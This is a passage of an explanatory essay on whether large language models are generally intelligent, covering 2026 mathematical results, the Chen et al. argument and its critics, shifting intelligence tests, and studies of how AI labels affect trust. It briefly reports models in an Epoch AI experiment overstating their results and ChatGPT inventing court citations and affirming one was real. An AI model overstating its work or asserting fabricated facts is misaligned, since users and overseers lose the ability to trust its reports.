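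The largest set of results is less clear evidence of breadth. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI hasn't released the model that produced them, so outsiders can't test what else it does well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It made progress on about 9 percent of them, which is remarkable for open problems but leaves most unsolved.

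### The case that LLMs already have general intelligence

The best-known argument that LLMs have reached general intelligence, published by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* in February 2026, predates all these results. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they look for both breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each field.

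They then remove requirements that people themselves don't meet. General intelligence doesn't demand perfection, since experts make mistakes, or mastery of everything, since nobody has that. It doesn't have to work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. What remains is a question about evidence, which they sort into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
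- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs had already reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly anyone reaches it, yet we still consider people generally intelligent.

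Chen and colleagues argue from performance to intelligence by inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees wet streets and dripping trees infers that it has rained, since a street-cleaning truck could explain the streets but not the trees. Similarly, memorized answers might explain why a model passes one exam, but they don't explain well why it also succeeds at conversation, olympiad problems, research questions and programming. In passages quoted by Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," and that we also infer other people's intelligence from their behavior, without looking inside their heads.

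Chen and colleagues use the same standard to answer several objections. Some critics say that LLMs have no world model, but Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. When critics complain that models invent facts, they reply that people have false memories too and often assert them confidently. A commenter at Daily Nous responds with a good objection, that philosophy professors can tell you roughly which questions they are likely to get wrong, whereas an LLM's mistakes are much harder to anticipate.

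The weakest part of the argument is the claim that we should accept the same evidence from a machine as from a person. We can infer a great deal from a person's gold medal in mathematics because human abilities tend to be correlated. If an LLM's abilities aren't, the same medal supports a much smaller conclusion. ARC-AGI-3 provided an example a month after the article appeared, when the best models already had expert-level skills but an ordinary person would have beaten them at simple games. As Tim Maudlin points out, an inference to the best explanation must use all the evidence, and the known unevenness of LLMs is part of it. Tests therefore have to cover the range of human abilities much more thoroughly for an LLM than for a person, although the unevenness doesn't refute the argument's conclusion.

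### The reply about robustness and novelty

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues quietly replaced this with success on benchmarks. A benchmark isolates one skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train for it. In 2014, for instance, the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges in a version of the Turing test by posing as a 13-year-old boy with imperfect English.

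They also argue that identical answers can come from very different processes. In one experiment, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed, but comparing only the ratings would have missed a difference. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the researchers had told them the evidence was uncertain.

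Their example from animal psychology is less persuasive. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could do the same with new photographs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus correctly observe that this doesn't prove flexible reasoning. But the pigeons had detected a pattern, because they had found a regularity that held for cases they had never seen. The example is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from one skill, but it doesn't count against narrow intelligence.

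The economic part of their case is weak too. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. They also cite evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But companies may fail to profit from a capable system because it costs too much, because the law restricts it, or because nobody has reorganized the work, just as intelligent people may be out of work.

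Events later in 2026 weakened several of their specific claims. They wrote that LLMs struggle with long tasks, but the best agents can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. They discounted models' solutions to open problems because some problems stay open only because they are obscure, and because the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. Obscurity can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open, since many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. A proof may still combine known techniques, but so do most human proofs. GPT-6 Astra's success on private games is direct evidence that it can handle novelty, an ability they had found missing.

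The warning about reliability has held up better. The models in Epoch AI's experiment overstated their results, much as the models in the news experiment were too confident. This matters for generality because anyone who works alone on an open-ended problem has to notice when an idea has failed. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also supports the complaint that performance depends on what people set up for the model. That complaint is weaker than it was, because the adapter is a general form of memory with no advice about the games.

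On balance, the same events make Chen and colleagues' conclusion more plausible than when they published it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis arguably belongs in their superhuman tier, although a human mathematician took part, and the games filled a serious gap in their evidence about new situations. But their definition requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and these include learning a job over months, finding a promising research idea and recognizing when one's own work is bad. Evidence on whether LLMs do these things as well as people is still thin or negative.

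### Whether LLMs are still narrow

A narrow system is competent in one field or a few. AlphaFold and the Tiny Recursive Model are narrow in this sense, but the strongest LLMs no longer are. A single LLM can prove theorems, repair software, translate a contract and learn an unfamiliar game.

"Broad but uneven" describes the strongest LLMs more accurately than "narrow" or "human-level". They exceed nearly everyone in some fields, and they know about more subjects than any person does. Yet they lack some abilities that most people have, above all the ability to keep learning from experience, and their weaknesses are harder to predict than a person's. Smaller and older LLMs are less general, and many of them still get almost nothing right in an unfamiliar game.

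A broader system isn't necessarily better at each task. Stockfish still plays far better chess than an LLM does on its own, but it can only play chess. An LLM agent can install Stockfish, use it to choose a move and then help its user with a tax return. Measuring the remaining distance to human generality will require harder tests than chess or puzzles. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

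## What calling AI intelligent does to people's judgment

Whenever machines pass a test of intelligence, researchers soon design a harder one. Some people conclude that critics will never admit a machine is intelligent, and others that the old tests were poor. The choice of test can also matter for business. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of experts must independently verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The panel would need a standard for judging such a claim, and the usual standards keep changing.

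### Why the tests keep changing

In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, though it could only play chess. People soon stopped treating chess as a test of thought. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had already described this habit in the 1970s, when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

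The same thing happened with later successes. Scientific American mentions image recognition, the game of Go, and a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, and the result barely made the news. A friend of Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote the article, thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

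Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to keep humans special. But his own guess about chess suggests a better reason to change a test. Suppose someone in 1979 thought that a program with general intelligence would have a 90 percent chance of becoming chess champion, and a program without it only a 1 percent chance. A win would then multiply the odds that the program has general intelligence by 90 (0.90 / 0.01). After learning how Deep Blue works, the same person might see that a narrow program can win and raise the 1 percent to 90 percent. A win would now multiply the odds by one, so the person can fairly stop counting it as evidence of general intelligence.

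Deep Blue still deserves some credit, because it was intelligent at chess under the functional definition. If choosing strong moves takes intelligence when Kasparov does it, the fact that Deep Blue is a computer isn't enough reason to say it chose them without intelligence.

Critics who change a test can show that they are improving it, and not just protecting a conclusion, by saying in advance what a pass would establish. ARC Prize does fairly well because it has replaced its puzzles twice but kept Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. Other standards have risen above what most people can do. Béchard jokes that to count as intelligent, a machine must now solve PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market.

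### Experiments on the word "AI"

Critics of the term "artificial intelligence" worry that it makes people trust software too much. Markus Langer and colleagues tested such labels in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021). In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they varied the name they gave a decision-making system, using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program". Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. For job evaluation, trust averaged 2.48 for "artificial intelligence", 3.06 for "algorithm" and 3.67 for "statistical model".

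Contrary to the critics' prediction, participants trusted the system least when it was called "artificial intelligence". Their trust was lower than for a "statistical model" by about a fifth of the scale's range. The label made no difference to whether they thought the system would do better than a human, so their distrust seems to have had little to do with its skill. Langer and colleagues did this work before ChatGPT, and people may now associate "AI" with different things.

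In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two AI tutors, where only one was described in human-like language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust that one. But in the first of the two main studies, when people chose for their own use, they picked products described as knowing, believing or deciding things about 57 percent of the time. Such language is the closest to calling a product intelligent, so the critics may have a point, though the effect was small and varied between products.

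For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages about LLMs or recommendation systems. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do". The plainer version used "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will match human doctors.

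The researchers analyzed the answers using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favored little or no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group did change their opinions after reading articles about the dangers of AI. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their view of AI's effect on society had shifted than if it hadn't. A single reading session can therefore change people's minds, but a text's content seems to matter much more than whether it uses human-like verbs for AI.

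Hou and colleagues caution that small effects might add up over years of exposure. Their experiment didn't test the term "AI" itself, since even the plainer version included the phrase "today's AI boom".

Changing the whole message has a clearer effect. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three short videos presenting LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated how far LLMs have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The researchers chose group sizes to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed smaller effects of the other two videos.

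Nine months later, the researchers got the same result with 604 people. This time they also tested how much people relied on an LLM's answers to factual questions. People who had watched the machine video, which explained how LLMs generate text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This is more useful than a general drop in trust, because a contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer.

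### Metaphors and trust

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and explain their choice. They collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). About 1 percent compared AI to a god and 0.5 percent to a thief.

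Over this period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 percent. On language-based measures, the warmth of the metaphors rose by 41 percent, but the competence they implied fell by 8 percent. People can evidently come to see AI as friendlier and more human without thinking it more capable.

Demographic differences and use of AI explained 12 percent of the variation in people's trust in it. Adding their metaphors for AI to the analysis raised this to 21 percent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. But this doesn't show that metaphors cause trust, because someone who already trusts AI may pick a flattering one.

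*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews evidence that people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who did worse. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Several other experiments found that people rely more on a system if they hear, or see for themselves, that it is accurate. This suggests that people respond to evidence about performance as well as to labels.

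### What the public and researchers believe

Many people misunderstand how chatbots work. In 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what ChatGPT does when it answers a question. About 45 percent said it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28 percent chose the correct option, that it predicts words using patterns it has learned. If ChatGPT did look up every answer, it would be like Block's lookup table, and people would be right to deny that it is intelligent.

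In a 2025 Elon University survey, 49 percent of American LLM users said the models were smarter than themselves. The question didn't separate knowledge from reasoning or learning, so someone could reasonably agree just because a model can supply more facts than they can.

Other surveys measure whether people think AI systems have experiences. For a 2024 paper, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that it clearly had none. 67 percent chose a number above 1. Someone who is almost certain that ChatGPT isn't conscious might answer 2, so this result doesn't show that two-thirds of people think it is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports probabilities instead. The median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024, and the median member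 of the public gave 5 percent.

In the best-known survey of researchers, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, collected answers from 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research.

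The survey question was whether "current approaches" would lead to general intelligence, and someone can doubt that while thinking that present systems are intelligent to some degree. People sometimes miss this distinction and cite the figure as evidence that most experts deny that AI is intelligent. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, and some respondents may have been thinking only of larger models trained on more text, not of the reinforcement learning and tools that contributed so much to later progress. The survey came before the mathematical results and game scores of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

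### Five experts with different questions

In September 2026, the science magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on what the "I" in AI means. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI intelligent at all?"; Antipov, 2026) summarizes them in Russian. The linguist Emily Bender, whose octopus thought experiment challenged the idea that text alone can teach meaning, was the most skeptical of the five. She argued that readers automatically assume there are thoughts behind coherent text, so they supply the meaning of a chatbot's answer themselves.

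Melanie Mitchell gave the example of a broken dishwasher. ChatGPT might tell the owner to press the red button to the left of the door, but the machine might have two red buttons. A person would look at it and probably work out which one to press, but a model that can write good instructions may not be able to apply them in an unfamiliar place. Mitchell also thinks social skills are part of intelligence. Someone who can't repair a car can find a good mechanic, explain the fault and arrange for help. She considers AI systems much worse than people at this.

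The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar takes the opposite view. She defines intelligence as learning from data and adapting to surroundings, and sees no reason not to call systems that do both intelligent. Her example is an AI weather model she helped create, which runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods and can forecast more accurately.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that intelligence is a single ability. She said that pursuing a particular result and exploring for its own sake are different skills that can interfere with each other. A small child, for example, may explore for hours by dropping things and opening boxes just to see what happens.

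Much of this disagreement arises because the experts were answering different questions. Anandkumar's example shows that a machine can detect patterns and predict well in one field. Mitchell's examples show that machines lack some human abilities, which Anandkumar can accept without changing her view of the weather model. Gopnik's view fits a definition with separate functions better than a single score. Bender's doubt is about meaning, so an accurate weather forecast wouldn't remove it.

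In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) complains that the experts mostly assume human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different without showing what makes them different. If Bender says that people attach meaning to words and machines don't, Downes argues, she should explain how people do it. Downes thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same. The complaint is fair, but the experts' failure to explain the difference isn't evidence that no difference exists.

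Gopnik has also compared AI to the folktale of stone soup, according to the Templeton Foundation. In the story, travelers claim to make soup from stones alone, but villagers add the carrots, onions and chicken. Similarly, an LLM depends on what huge numbers of people have written, so those people deserve some of the credit for what it does. The model could still be doing something intelligent, since people also learn most of what they know from others.

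### Bender's case against the term

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy introduced it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. According to Bender, it was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy and his coauthors needed one name for a varied set of problems and wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, a neighboring field. Companies now use it for systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender thinks the shared name makes separate systems, built for separate purposes, look like one technology that can learn to do all of these things.

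She is right that the success of one of these systems is no evidence about another. AlphaFold's accuracy doesn't show that a bank's AI can judge loan applicants fairly, and advertising a product as "powered by AI" encourages customers to overlook this. Emily Tucker, the director of Georgetown Law's privacy center, shares the concern and wrote in *Artifice and Intelligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the center would stop using the term "AI".

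Bender's argument doesn't rule out an important similarity between these systems. Like engines, they can differ greatly inside and still perform the same function. A term can be useful even if somebody first chose it to raise money. The claim that every system has its own purpose no longer fits the strongest LLMs.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sinha argues that such terms distort people's understanding and derail policy, and that both fear of rogue machines and utopian hype rest on broken metaphors. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that changing the wording has little immediate effect on people's opinions, though hearing a president repeat a phrase might affect them more than a single reading session.

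### What overrating and underrating cost

In 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a client's claim against the airline Avianca. He and a colleague filed a brief that cited six nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. Schwartz had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Schwartz clearly overrated AI, but the word "intelligence" may not have been the reason. He told the court that he thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine, which was also one of the most common comparisons in Cheng and colleagues' survey. A search engine finds existing documents, but ChatGPT was generating text that looked like legal citations. Even a modest, mechanical description can therefore mislead people if it is wrong about what the system does.

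People can also underrate a system because they refuse to believe it is intelligent. For example, an emergency planner might dismiss AI hurricane forecasts as mere pattern matching and use the main American physics model instead. If the planner prepared all of a straight coast within the average error on either side of a five-day forecast, they would have to cover about 720 nautical miles with the physics model, compared with about 330 with DeepMind's more accurate system, based on errors from the 2025 Atlantic season.

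People also underrate AI when they assume that its present limits are permanent. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, observes that OpenAI went from models good at grade-school mathematics to its Navier-Stokes result in three years. Anyone who concluded in 2023 that a text predictor could never do mathematical research would have been badly prepared for 2026. But Mukunda warns against projecting the trend forward, because learning more gets harder the more one knows.

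### Naming the function and the field

A simple way to avoid both errors is to say what a system does and in which field. "AlphaFold predicts protein structure" credits it with a remarkable ability without suggesting that it can choose a patient's treatment. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend describing systems this way, by the capacities they have demonstrated. They think fluent language makes people see a mind in a system, much as they see faces in clouds, even when they know it is a computer.

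But naming a function doesn't prove that a system performs it. Bender mentions software that purports to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. That description names a function and a field, but anyone who believed it would be badly misled. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of the same problem in 1976, in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*. He wrote that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he needs to prove, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested giving it a meaningless name, such as "G0034", and then trying to convince people that it understands something.

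A good description should also include how well a system works and under what conditions. A doctor using the pneumonia network, for example, needed to know that it did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

This approach is harder to use with LLMs. "Predicts the next word" is accurate, but it describes only an LLM's output at each step and leaves out nearly everything users care about. A list of everything an LLM is known to do would be too long to read and would still leave out tasks nobody has tried. Calling an LLM broadly but unevenly intelligent at least warns people to expect abilities that aren't on any list.

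Someone deciding whether to rely on an LLM still needs to know how it performs on the task at hand. For a lawyer, a useful description might be "drafts legal arguments but may invent the cases it cites".
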